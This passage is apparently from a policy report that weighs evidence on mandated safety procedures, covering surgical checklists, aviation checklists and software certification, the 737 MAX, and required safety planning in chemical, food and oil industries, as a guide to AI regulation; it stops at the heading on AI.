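How well a team carries out the checklist also matters, though how much is unclear. In *Causal analysis of World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) returned to one of the two Norwegian hospitals to study how the checklist might have improved outcomes. When teams completed all three parts, more patients received antibiotics before the first cut (63.1%, up from 54.5%) and more had warming blankets (42.4%, up from 35.3%). Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

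Care improved, as the theory predicts, but by too little to explain the fall in infections. If staff gave early antibiotics and warming blankets independently of each other, the share of patients who received neither fell from about 29% to 21%. Even if each measure prevented every infection in the patients who received it, infections would have fallen by only about 28%, but they fell by about half. The rest may be due to better communication, as the checklist's designers would hope, or to a background trend or a different mix of patients.

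Hospitals' own records are a poor guide to how well teams carry out the checklist. In *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) compared staff records with video of the pause before the first cut in 212 blood-vessel procedures at one center between 2021 and 2022. Staff recorded doing 95.5% of the items on average, but the videos showed that they did 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause or to complete it properly.

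This was one hospital, and video studies elsewhere have found teams completing nearly all of the checklist. So the gap between records and practice varies, and a hospital can't tell from the forms how large its own gap is. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, describes studies of how teams actually complete the checklist as scarce, though hospitals had used it for more than a decade. In *How We Really WHO* (2025), Yoong, Reilly and colleagues set out to observe its use in obstetrics and gynecology because they had the impression that it had become a "tickbox" exercise.

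### Whether to make a checklist compulsory

Ontario's mandate gave hospitals a strong reason to report high checklist use. A staff member in each hospital, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published the totals. Reported use was 92% in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98% afterward. Nearly all hospitals said they had run some training or educational program, but the province did not require team training before reporting began.

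Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician and a pioneer of patient safety, didn't believe the figures. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, he argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams had not used it. According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he cited British observers who found teams completing the pre-surgery checks in 55% of cases and the post-surgery checks in only 9%, and a Dutch study that found full compliance in 39% of operations. Leape also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear.

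He also wrote that the checklist should probably not be required by law yet, because "regulation works best when a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm". On this view, a mandate is useful for getting the last few hospitals to adopt a practice once most doctors believe in it. If the mandate comes earlier, hospitals where doctors don't believe in the practice will complete the paperwork without following it.

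Leape told AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, that he had "a very strong bias" in favor of checklists and had first assumed that something must be wrong with the study. The Ontario researchers answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They had used the same method as the studies that found large benefits, yet few critics considered that the checklist might be less effective than those studies suggested. They pointed out that halving deaths would require preventing more deaths than even perfect care could prevent, according to earlier research.

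Both explanations fit the Ontario results. If a properly used checklist prevents 20% of deaths and teams use it properly in 45% of operations, deaths would fall by 9%, almost exactly what happened in Ontario. Deaths would also fall by 9% if every team used the checklist properly and it prevented only 9% of deaths, or if it did nothing and surgery was getting safer anyway. There were also too few deaths, roughly 700 to 770 in each period, to distinguish a 9% fall from no change.

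The cause of the failure matters less to someone deciding whether to pass a mandate than it does to a surgeon. An opinion piece on the medical site KevinMD (2014) makes this point by comparing a checklist with a drug. In a good trial, researchers count all the patients who were supposed to take the drug, including those who didn't, because some patients will also fail to take it when doctors prescribe it. Likewise, if compulsory checklists lead many teams to tick boxes without doing the checks, that is a result of the mandate. But a mandate that also required training or had outsiders observe operations might work better.

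The Ontario data only weakly support the idea that compulsion itself was the problem. If enthusiasm mattered, hospitals that adopted the checklist early should have benefited more than those that waited until public reporting was about to begin, but Urbach and colleagues found no substantial difference. England's experience fits Leape's view better, since staff who saw the catheter program as an order from above rarely took it seriously. Infections still fell in England, though, probably in part because of earlier government policies that staff had found just as heavy-handed. Pressure from above may work so slowly that a study of a single program can miss its effect.

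The case for checklists is reasonably good. They probably reduce complications when a team accepts them, learns how to use them and would otherwise often forget the steps they list. Their effect on deaths is uncertain, especially in rich countries, and is almost certainly smaller than the early studies suggested. The case for making checklists compulsory is much weaker. Within months of a mandate, hospitals can report nearly perfect compliance, but nobody has shown that a mandate makes patients safer, though the main study of one didn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

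Ontario's reporting rule took effect across the province at once. Had the province introduced it region by region, in an order chosen by lottery, researchers could have compared hospitals under the mandate with hospitals still free to choose. They could also have sent observers into a sample of operating rooms to check whether teams were doing what the forms said.

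## What aviation checklists and software rules show

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from pilots, who had used it for decades without trials like those in medicine. The way regulators approve flight software is a closer precedent for AI law.

### The crash of the Model 299

On October 30, 1935, Boeing's Model 299, a four-engine bomber and the favorite in a US Army competition, took off from Wright Field in Ohio. It climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of the five men aboard, including the Army pilot, Major Ployer Hill, who was flying the type for the first time.

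Crews lock a parked aircraft's control surfaces so the wind can't move them. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), investigators concluded that the elevator, the part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose, was still locked at takeoff. They couldn't tell whether the crew had failed to unlock it or the mechanism had stuck. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, a survivor said that neither pilot had unlocked it. He added that earlier aircraft had used a piece of wood with a red streamer as a lock, while the Model 299's locks were internal. The new design had therefore removed a visible reminder.

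The Army Air Corps responded by writing checklists for takeoff, flight and landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013). A British squadron commander had written something similar for the Bristol Fighter in 1918, but pilots had usually memorized such lists, and British pilots still had to in 1937.

Popular accounts add that pilots with checklists then flew the Army's first B-17s, the production version of the Model 299, for 1.8 million miles without a serious accident. Some say there were no accidents at all, but one of the 13 aircraft nosed over on landing in December 1936 after its brakes seized. Even a record without serious accidents is weak evidence for checklists, because it is short and nobody flew the same aircraft without a checklist for comparison. At 200 miles an hour, 1.8 million miles is 9,000 hours of flying. By the 3/n rule, a clean record of that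 length shows only that serious accidents happened less than about once in 3,000 hours. During the Second World War, the Army counted about 1,600 B-17 accidents within the United States alone. Checklists therefore didn't make the B-17 a safe aircraft, although these accidents don't show that checklists failed, since many of the crews had little experience.

### How pilots use checklists

Crews can either read each checklist item aloud, carry it out and report the result, or set up the aircraft from memory and then use the checklist to confirm that they missed nothing. The second method is faster, but it provides a backup only if the pilots look at each control again.

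Deciding how long a checklist should be is also hard. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes two views. From an engineering viewpoint, a checklist meant to verify the aircraft's setup should include every item. From a psychological viewpoint, it should also suit human limitations, which can mean leaving out less important items so that pilots pay attention to the rest.

Researchers were late to study how to design checklists. AIN (2023) reports that after two accidents in the 1980s, American investigators asked for research into which ways of presenting a checklist worked best. For the resulting NASA study, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) interviewed airline pilots, watched crews at work and read accident reports. They found that some pilots answered from memory, ran several items together, or glanced at a control and saw the setting they expected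 to see. Pressure to depart on time made this worse, as did airline mergers, after which crews had to learn unfamiliar procedures. Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots answer with the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", rather than "set" or "checked".

Pilots often make checklist errors, even on ordinary flights. NASA researchers Key Dismukes and Benjamin Berman observed 60 airline flights and counted 194 such errors, about three per flight. None of the flights crashed, because most errors do no harm and other safeguards catch many of the rest.

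### Three takeoffs without flaps

Flaps and slats are movable panels on a wing that let an aircraft fly safely at low speed. Most airliners can't take off normally without extending them, so the checklist includes this step, and a warning sounds if the crew forgets it.

In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, killing 156 people, including two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to check that the flaps and slats were extended. The takeoff warning system had no electrical power, and investigators never found out why.

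A year later, Delta Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas/Fort Worth, and 14 people died. This crew did read the checklist. When the flight engineer called out "flaps", the first officer answered with the correct setting, but the flaps were not extended. Stating the value aloud, as Degani and Wiener later recommended, therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it. The warning failed here too. The NTSB also criticized Delta for being slow to update its procedures after a merger, and the aviation regulator for not pressing the airline hard enough.

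Spanair Flight 5022 crashed in Madrid in August 2008, killing 154 people. The crew had returned to the stand for a repair and was running late. The captain interrupted one checklist before the flaps item, and in the final checks the first officer read out the expected values without confirming them. Again no warning sounded. After the Detroit crash, the aircraft's manufacturer had recommended testing the warning system before every flight, but Spanair didn't require this.

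### What accident reports can establish

These reports show convincingly how a missed item can kill people, but they can't show how often checklists prevent accidents. Suppose crews forget to set the flaps on one takeoff in 10,000, or 1,000 times in ten million takeoffs. If the checklist catches 99% of these mistakes and the warning catches nine of the remaining ten, there is one crash. Investigators will describe a crew that misused its checklist, although the checklist caught 990 of the mistakes. They would write the same report if the checklist had caught almost none of the mistakes and the warning had caught nearly all of them.

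Simulators allow fairer comparisons, and the results don't always favor the newer kind of checklist. In a small NASA experiment in 1992, crews faced conflicting signs of engine trouble. Three quarters of the crews using an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state shut down the less damaged engine, compared with one quarter of those using paper. The crews with the electronic checklist apparently trusted it too much.

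The long use of checklists is also evidence for them, since airlines have had decades to notice if they were worthless. But flying became safer over those decades for many other reasons, including jet engines, better navigation, crew training and thorough accident investigation. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, credits the most significant recent improvement to a computer system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the 1935 crash, by leading to the checklist, has "almost unquestionably" saved thousands of lives. That is plausible, but no trial supports it, and nobody can separate the checklist's effect from those of the other improvements.

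### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators must approve software whose faults nobody has found yet. American rules require any "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as about one failure in a billion flight hours.

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives two explanations for the one-in-a-billion figure. In the first, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and none should be expected across the fleet, each failure must occur less than once in a billion hours. The second starts with older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. About 10% of these accidents, or one per ten million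 hours, came from system failures. Dividing that rate among 100 possible failures also gives one per billion hours.

Testing can't show that software meets this target, since it would take hundreds of thousands of years. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively, but a complex system can have more states than anyone can identify or test. Manufacturers may therefore use "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and finding errors, which must be stricter when a failure would do more harm.

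For software, that process usually follows a standard called DO-178, written by committees of manufacturers, regulators and other experts. The current version is DO-178C. The table gives Rushby's count of the objectives at each level in the previous version, DO-178B.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest accepted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | A | 66 |
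| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

DO-178C, issued in 2012, is mainly a set of supplements on newer programming methods, and it raised the Level A total to 71.

At Level A, the developer must write plans and detailed requirements, review them, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People outside the development team must do some of the checks. The tests must also meet a demanding coverage standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

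For example, suppose the software allows reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, only if both the left and the right landing gear are carrying weight. Three tests are enough. The software must allow reverse thrust when there is weight on both sides, and block it when there is weight on only the left and when there is weight on only the right.

Aviation software regulation is the closest parallel in an established field to the case for procedural AI rules, because regulators who can't measure a failure rate accept evidence of a careful process instead. But the law also sets a required result, and an aircraft can't carry passengers until the regulator has approved it. American state laws on frontier AI contain neither requirement.

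### Whether the objectives lower the failure rate

The weak point is the link between the objectives and the failure rates in the table. Rushby calls it a conundrum because the targets are probabilities of failure, while the objectives all concern correctness. Nobody has shown why completing 66 objectives rather than 65 should make a failure 100 times rarer.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by an expert committee advising the US government, describes a study that compared software certified to Levels A and B of DO-178B. The study found no discernible difference in the faults that remained, many of them serious. The main extra requirement at Level A was MC/DC testing. In a survey the committee also cites, 59% of respondents said that this testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did, while 75% found the time and money it required substantial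 or nearly prohibitive. The study is evidence against the idea that going from Level B to Level A makes failures 100 times rarer, but it doesn't show that DO-178B is useless, because the two levels share almost all their objectives.

The National Research Council committee was blunter about certification schemes that treat a strict process as proof of less than one failure in a billion hours, writing that such claims have "no scientific basis". The passage criticizes certification schemes in general and does not name DO-178B, but the same objection applies to reading the table above as a guarantee.

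Rushby offers a way to connect process with failure rates. A careful process can't make a program fail rarely, but it can make it more likely that the program contains no dangerous fault at all. A program without such a fault never fails dangerously, so

P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Development work reduces the chance that a program is imperfect, and testing puts an upper bound on how often an imperfect program would fail. Rushby guesses from known incidents that recent flight software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. If testing alone shows that an imperfect program would fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the development process must have reduced the chance of imperfection to about one in 10,000. To reach the target of one failure in a billion hours with the same testing, that chance would have to be one in a million. By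 this rough estimate, DO-178B is valuable but falls short of its target by a factor of 100.

The safety record is nonetheless excellent. Writing in 2011, Rushby knew of no passenger crash that investigators had blamed on a software error. The standard probably contributed, but he lists other possible causes. New aircraft resemble old ones, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. Few companies write the software, most have long experience, and investigators examine every accident. He worried that outsourcing to less experienced firms was eroding some of these advantages. The National Research Council suggested that developers are also more careful when they know that lives depend on their code. Rules can encourage this attitude. One engineer told the committee that once managers had to spend money on safety, they became more willing to consider better practices in general.

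A similar rule had a much worse record in computer security. Under the Common Criteria, independent evaluators check documents and tests for a product's security features. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 through an evaluation, but attackers kept finding holes in it. For Windows Server 2003, the company analyzed likely attacks and scanned the code automatically for errors. The new system had critical vulnerabilities at about half the rate of Windows 2000, even before it was evaluated. These figures come from Microsoft, which had a representative on the committee. They suggest that a process works better when it targets the faults that cause harm, and that evaluators could learn little from documents about security features about coding errors elsewhere in the system.

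The committee would have developers state exactly what they claim about a system's safety and give direct evidence for it, using whatever methods they like. This is more flexible than DO-178B and makes it harder for developers to pass off a completed process as proof of safety. But their arguments can still be bad. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case, the document arguing that it was safe, was worthless. Rushby thinks a common standard at least provides a solid minimum, because many experts have debated it.

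Whoever writes the standard should also record what each step is for. Rushby notes that MC/DC testing can serve three purposes: testing the code thoroughly, forcing developers to write detailed requirements, and exposing code that no requirement explains. DO-178B allows substitutes that meet an objective's "intent", but it mostly doesn't state the intent. A company could therefore replace MC/DC with a newer method that tests the code just as well and unknowingly lose the other two benefits.

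### When the requirement is wrong

Software that follows its specification perfectly is still dangerous if the specification is wrong. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 with the reverse-thrust rule from the earlier example landed in Warsaw in heavy wind. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when there was weight on both sides of the landing gear, so the aircraft slid along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment, and people died. The software met its specification and would have passed all three tests, but its designers had wrongly assumed that an aircraft without weight on both sides must still be in the air.

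Rushby finds that essentially all known failures of flight software come from flawed requirements rather than programming errors. DO-178B is good at making code match its requirements, so the remaining danger lies mostly in how the requirements are written.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the hardest case for defenders of required safety processes. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots countered it.

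Before designing a system in detail, a manufacturer has to assess how bad each possible failure would be. That assessment determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly engineers must develop the system. The NTSB reported that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize and correct it within seconds. It checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. On the flights that crashed, the faulty sensor reading also set off several other alerts that confused the crews.

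The FAA allows a major failure to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Its rule that no single failure may cause a disaster also applies only to failures classified as catastrophic. Once Boeing chose the wrong category, it could rely on a single sensor and still appear to comply. More careful programming would not have helped, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do.

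Outside checks also failed. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Rushby had defended a similar arrangement, arguing that insiders know the system better than external reviewers, while conceding that it can look like a conflict of interest. During development, Boeing increased MCAS's control over the tail to about four times the original amount. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

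After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, relying on a notice that reminded pilots how to respond. The second crash came three months later. The FAA had waited even though it had an estimate of the danger and the legal power to ground the aircraft, two things that many advocates of stronger AI rules want regulators to have.

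The 737 MAX shows that later steps can't make up for a bad hazard assessment if they all rely on it. A second team that had to assess the hazard without seeing Boeing's answer might have caught the mistake, but another review of whether the code matched its requirements would not have. The failure doesn't mean the process was worthless, since the same rules had covered thousands of aircraft with very few comparable failures.

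In 2020 Congress told the FAA to demand clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots must respond. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and to consider what happens if they don't. But the FAA says that calculating the probability of crew error is not yet feasible. If a warning seems recognizable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may still assume that the pilots will respond correctly.

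## What mandated safety planning achieved in other industries

Studies of checklists and flight-software standards are only indirect evidence about AI laws that make developers write and follow their own safety plans. Manufacturing provides closer evidence, because many manufacturers have had to write such plans since around 1990. In American states that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, releases of those chemicals fell more than elsewhere. The evidence on food safety is mixed, and nobody has shown whether required plans prevent rare disasters such as refinery explosions.

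### Separating a law's effect from a trend

Suppose factories in a state with a planning law cut their average yearly releases from 100 tons to 60, while similar factories in states without one went from 100 tons to 75. Releases fell by 25 tons even without the law, so its estimated effect is 40 − 25 = 15 tons. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law. That may be wrong if a state passed the law because its voters care about pollution, since those voters may also put pressure on factories in other ways.

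Results without a comparison group can mislead here too, as they did with catheter infections. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a voluntary program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the metal-finishing industry launched in 1998. About 300 firms joined, and they had clearly reduced their environmental impact since 1992, the program's baseline year. But Jason Scott Johnston of the University of Pennsylvania found that many of the improvements came before the program began, and concluded that the program's effect was limited at best.

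In another study that Coglianese and Nash describe, Richard Andrews and his collaborators surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Some had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer insisted on it. Their managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without such a system, but no more improvement in other areas. These results are self-reported, and people who have just built a system have a reason to think it is helping.

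### Pollution plans in 14 states

In the early 1990s, 14 states started requiring industrial facilities to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares manufacturing plants under a planning law with those elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants that had to plan, and these plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report Bennear's estimate that they cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

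This is the best evidence that management-based regulation can work, but it has weaknesses. The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which companies report their own releases, often estimated rather than measured. Plants in every state report to the same database, so ordinary carelessness should affect the figures equally in states with and without planning laws. But a planning law could also change how companies report. A company that studies its chemicals closely might discover releases it had missed, which would hide part of the law's effect, or it might switch to an estimation method that gives lower figures, which would exaggerate the effect. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can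 verify the numbers.

Weight is also a crude measure of danger. A pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen, so a plant could release fewer pounds and still become more dangerous.

The Brandeis research partly addresses the worry that states with planning laws were different to begin with. It covers a wider range of state pollution-prevention programs and makes use of differences in when states adopted them. As in the Norwegian checklist trial, the staggered start makes a background trend a less likely explanation for the results. It found strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases, but it used the same kind of company-reported data, so it can't show whether the reports were accurate.

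### Massachusetts and its toxics planners

Massachusetts has one of the best-known planning laws, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Nash, 2012) reports that an early draft would have let the state ban toxic chemicals. Industry and environmental groups then compromised on a duty to plan. Companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals must report their use every year, pay a fee, and update a plan for reducing it every two years. A state-certified planner must approve the plan. The company has to consider alternatives and explain its decisions, but it doesn't have to carry out the plan or reduce its chemical use.

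Chemical use fell anyway. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2011) gives the state's figures for industries and chemicals that the law covered throughout 1990 to 2005. Their use of toxic chemicals fell by 40% and their on-site releases fell by 91%, after adjusting for changes in production. Between 2000 and 2008, use fell by 37% before this adjustment and by 20% after it, so almost half of the apparent improvement came from factories making less.

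These figures are weak evidence of what the law itself achieved. The companies reported them, and Massey works for an institute that the law created. Nash notes that the state had not checked whether factories in other states had made similar cuts. Federal air pollution rules also became stricter in the same period, and they would have reduced releases with or without a plan.

Planners' experience suggests that planning is most useful at first. In a 2008 survey, 70% of respondents said they always or usually found new ways to reduce toxics in their first round of planning, according to the TURA program's *TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021). This fell to 36% in the second round. In later rounds, only 4% usually found something new, and another 23% sometimes did. Only about a third of the companies responded, and they may have been the more engaged ones, in which case the figures for all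 companies would be lower.

But chemical use kept falling after the new ideas ran out. A 40% reduction over 15 years is about 3.3% a year, and Nash gives a 21% reduction between 2000 and 2009 for a later group of companies, or about 2.6% a year. Companies may have kept carrying out ideas from their early plans, or something other than planning may have caused much of the decline from the start. Bennear's data come from the 1990s, when most of the plans were new, so they can't show whether a planning law keeps working for decades.

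Interviews with planners are less favorable than the state's totals. Campbell and Levenstein conclude in *Low-Hanging Fruit* that planning brought only limited change. According to Massey's description of their research, some planners led real changes while others resisted them, and Campbell and Levenstein partly blamed the state for not setting clear standards for a good plan. When program staff interviewed 20 in-house planners in 2019, more than half said they didn't use the state's planning guidance. Several planners said their operations had hardly changed, so they saw little room to improve on their first efforts.

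The law has more clearly succeeded in producing information. Nash contrasts it with the federal Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let the EPA order safety tests if a chemical might pose an "unreasonable risk". Critics called this a catch-22, because the agency often needed test results to show that risk. By 2009 it had required tests for only about 200 of more than 80,000 chemicals. Congress made tests easier to order in 2016. Voluntary reporting did little better. When the EPA asked companies for information about nanomaterials, substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a meter, 29 responded, covering about a tenth of the materials on the market.

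In Massachusetts, companies must report their use of listed chemicals, and nobody has to estimate the risk first. When officials considered stricter treatment of formaldehyde, they could look up which companies were using it. But the law doesn't require companies to test whether a chemical is harmful, so officials learned a great deal about where companies used toxic chemicals and very little new about the harm those chemicals cause.

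### Hazard plans in food plants

Starting in 1996, federal rules required meat and poultry plants to write hazard plans. The rules also set limits on salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Government inspectors took the samples for salmonella testing, so the results don't depend on what companies chose to report.

Before the rules took effect, about 20% of chicken carcasses tested positive for salmonella. In the first year under the new rules, the rate in large plants was about 11%. The rate rose to about 16% by 2005, although every plant still needed a hazard plan. By then, a federal appeals court had ruled that the US Department of Agriculture could not close a meat plant just because it failed the salmonella tests. In 2006 the department tightened its testing program and warned that it might publish the results of plants with weak records. By 2008 the rate had fallen to about 7%.

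The samples weren't a random selection of the country's chickens, so these figures are rough. Still, the duty to plan didn't change, so it can't explain why contamination rose and then fell again. The limits and the threat of bad publicity are more likely explanations. The first fall could also owe more to the limits than to the plans, since both were introduced together.

Safer chicken didn't clearly improve people's health. Salmonella infections per person in the United States hardly changed over the same decade, perhaps because people also catch salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets. Infections with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* fell much further, but the government had banned the sale of ground beef containing that strain in 1994, before it required hazard plans.

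Coglianese and Crum cite one study, by Minor and Parrett, that found fewer foodborne illnesses after a hazard-planning rule for fruit juice. The rule also requires processors to reduce the most dangerous germ in their product 100,000-fold, so it mandates an outcome as well as planning. The study is encouraging evidence for combining the two, but it can't show what planning would have achieved alone.

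### Refineries and oil platforms

Two federal rules from the 1990s require American plants that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to assess their risks and write procedures for preventing accidents. Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania analyzed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. As Coglianese and Nash report, he found that economic, regulatory and community factors all influenced accident and injury rates. But companies had reported the accidents themselves, and because all the facilities were subject to the same planning rule, he couldn't compare them with similar plants that had no duty to plan.

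One participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe guessed that the paperwork for one of these rules takes close to 100,000 hours of management time a year. Spread over 15,000 facilities, that is less than seven hours each. Either most facilities had simple hazards, or many of their managers spent little time thinking about them.

Small accidents are common enough to count, but the rules exist mainly to prevent disasters. Suppose that disasters happen once every ten years on average and that a rule halves the rate. Over 20 years, the expected number of disasters would be two without the rule and one with it. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be a 41% chance of at most one disaster in that time. By the time anyone had enough data, the industry would have changed so much that the comparison would mean little.

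Researchers can count smaller accidents instead of major ones, but these may have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The year before, the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, but managers had treated them as a sign that the whole refinery was safe.

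The Texas City refinery had a legal duty to manage the risk of explosions, but federal inspectors had rarely checked whether refineries were doing so. In the ten years before the explosion, they carried out only nine comprehensive planned inspections of the kind meant for such plants, none of them at a refinery. The explosion is evidence that a planning rule can fail when there is almost no inspection, but it doesn't show how the same rule would perform with regular inspections.

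Offshore oil provides a notorious example of an empty plan. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill, BP had a legally required spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the regulator had approved. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live in the Gulf, and its expert contacts included a scientist who had died several years earlier. After the spill, the American government required offshore operators to adopt broader safety management systems.

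After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required each operator to write a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. No platform disaster of that size has happened in British waters since. This is encouraging, but operators also had to fit emergency valves on their pipelines, which would have made another such disaster less likely even without safety cases.

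A National Academies committee that studied the design of safety rules also found a "paucity of systematic empirical evidence" about the merits of different designs. Coglianese presented this to pipeline regulators as one of the committee's initial observations.

### Why some plans worked better than others

| Rule | Must firms carry out the plan? | Who measured the result? | Comparison group? | Result |
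| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxics planning in 14 states | Not in Massachusetts | Firms | Yes | Releases fell by more than elsewhere |
| Hazard plans for meat and poultry | Yes | Government inspectors | No | Salmonella on chickens fell, rose and fell again |
| Accident prevention at chemical plants | Yes | Mostly firms | No | Unknown |
| British offshore safety cases | Yes | Firms and the regulator | No | No disaster like Piper Alpha since |

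Nobody has clearly shown that a legal duty to carry out the plan helps, though it seems obvious that it should. The strongest result in the table comes partly from Massachusetts, where companies are allowed to ignore their plans, while BP's refinery had a legal duty to follow its safety procedures. This may be because companies don't need a legal duty to do things that save them money.

Suppose looking for a safer process costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a change worth $20,000 to the company. The expected gain is $6,000, so a manager who cares only about profit won't look. A planning law forces the manager to look, and if the search succeeds, the company will make the change voluntarily. But if the only safer process would cost an extra $50,000, the manager can record the cost, reject the process and still comply.

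Many of the successes in Massachusetts were probably of the first kind. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* describes Acushnet, a company that had spent $20,000 a year on a toxic solvent for cleaning metal parts. It switched to a water-based cleaner that was cheaper and worked just as well. Acushnet was already committed to environmental planning, but its director of environmental affairs credited the law with pushing it further.

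Nash warns that planning could become "an empty exercise" if Massachusetts extended its law to nanomaterials, because many of the companies it would cover are in business to develop those materials and phasing them out would be against their interests. Many participants at the Harvard conference also doubted that planning alone could get companies to make the large investments behind the most significant environmental improvements. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

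Inspections of workplace safety programs seem to reduce injuries most when inspectors check more than whether a written program exists. Since 1991, California has required employers to have a written injury prevention program. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, found that injury rates fell by more than 20% over two years at firms that inspectors had cited for failing to train workers, investigate injuries or correct hazards. They found no such fall at firms cited only for lacking a written program. But inspectors cited the more specific failures in only about 5% of inspections. The true effect may also be smaller than 20%, because firms with unusually many injuries in one year tend to have fewer in the next even without inspections.

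Inspectors understandably check only that a plan exists, since they can do that in a minute, whereas judging its quality may take weeks and a good deal of engineering knowledge. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a guide to regulatory methods, lists the difficulty of knowing whether firms are planning responsibly as the main drawback of this kind of rule. Coglianese and Lazer add that "good management" is itself ambiguous.

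Managers' attitudes may matter more than plans or inspections. Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied pulp and paper mills in four countries. Coglianese and Nash report that he classified the mills' managers on a scale from "true believers" to "environmental laggards", and that the more committed managers ran cleaner mills. If commitment produces both good plans and good results, forcing an uncommitted company to write a plan may achieve very little. Bennear's results are evidence against the strongest version of this view, since plants improved under laws that covered both willing and unwilling companies. Enforcement can also change attitudes. Some companies now regarded as environmental leaders began to take the environment seriously only after regulators took major action against them.

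Regulators and the public can use data on results to press companies whose managers remain uncommitted. Massey describes a 2004 article in which O'Rourke and Lee predicted that progress under the Massachusetts law would level off once every willing company had made its changes and the rest were just filing plans. They suggested using the state's data to identify lagging companies so that the public could press them to improve. The Department of Agriculture's threat to publish salmonella results worked similarly, but it was possible only because inspectors could test a chicken and get a clear answer within days.

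## Whether the evidence carries over to AI

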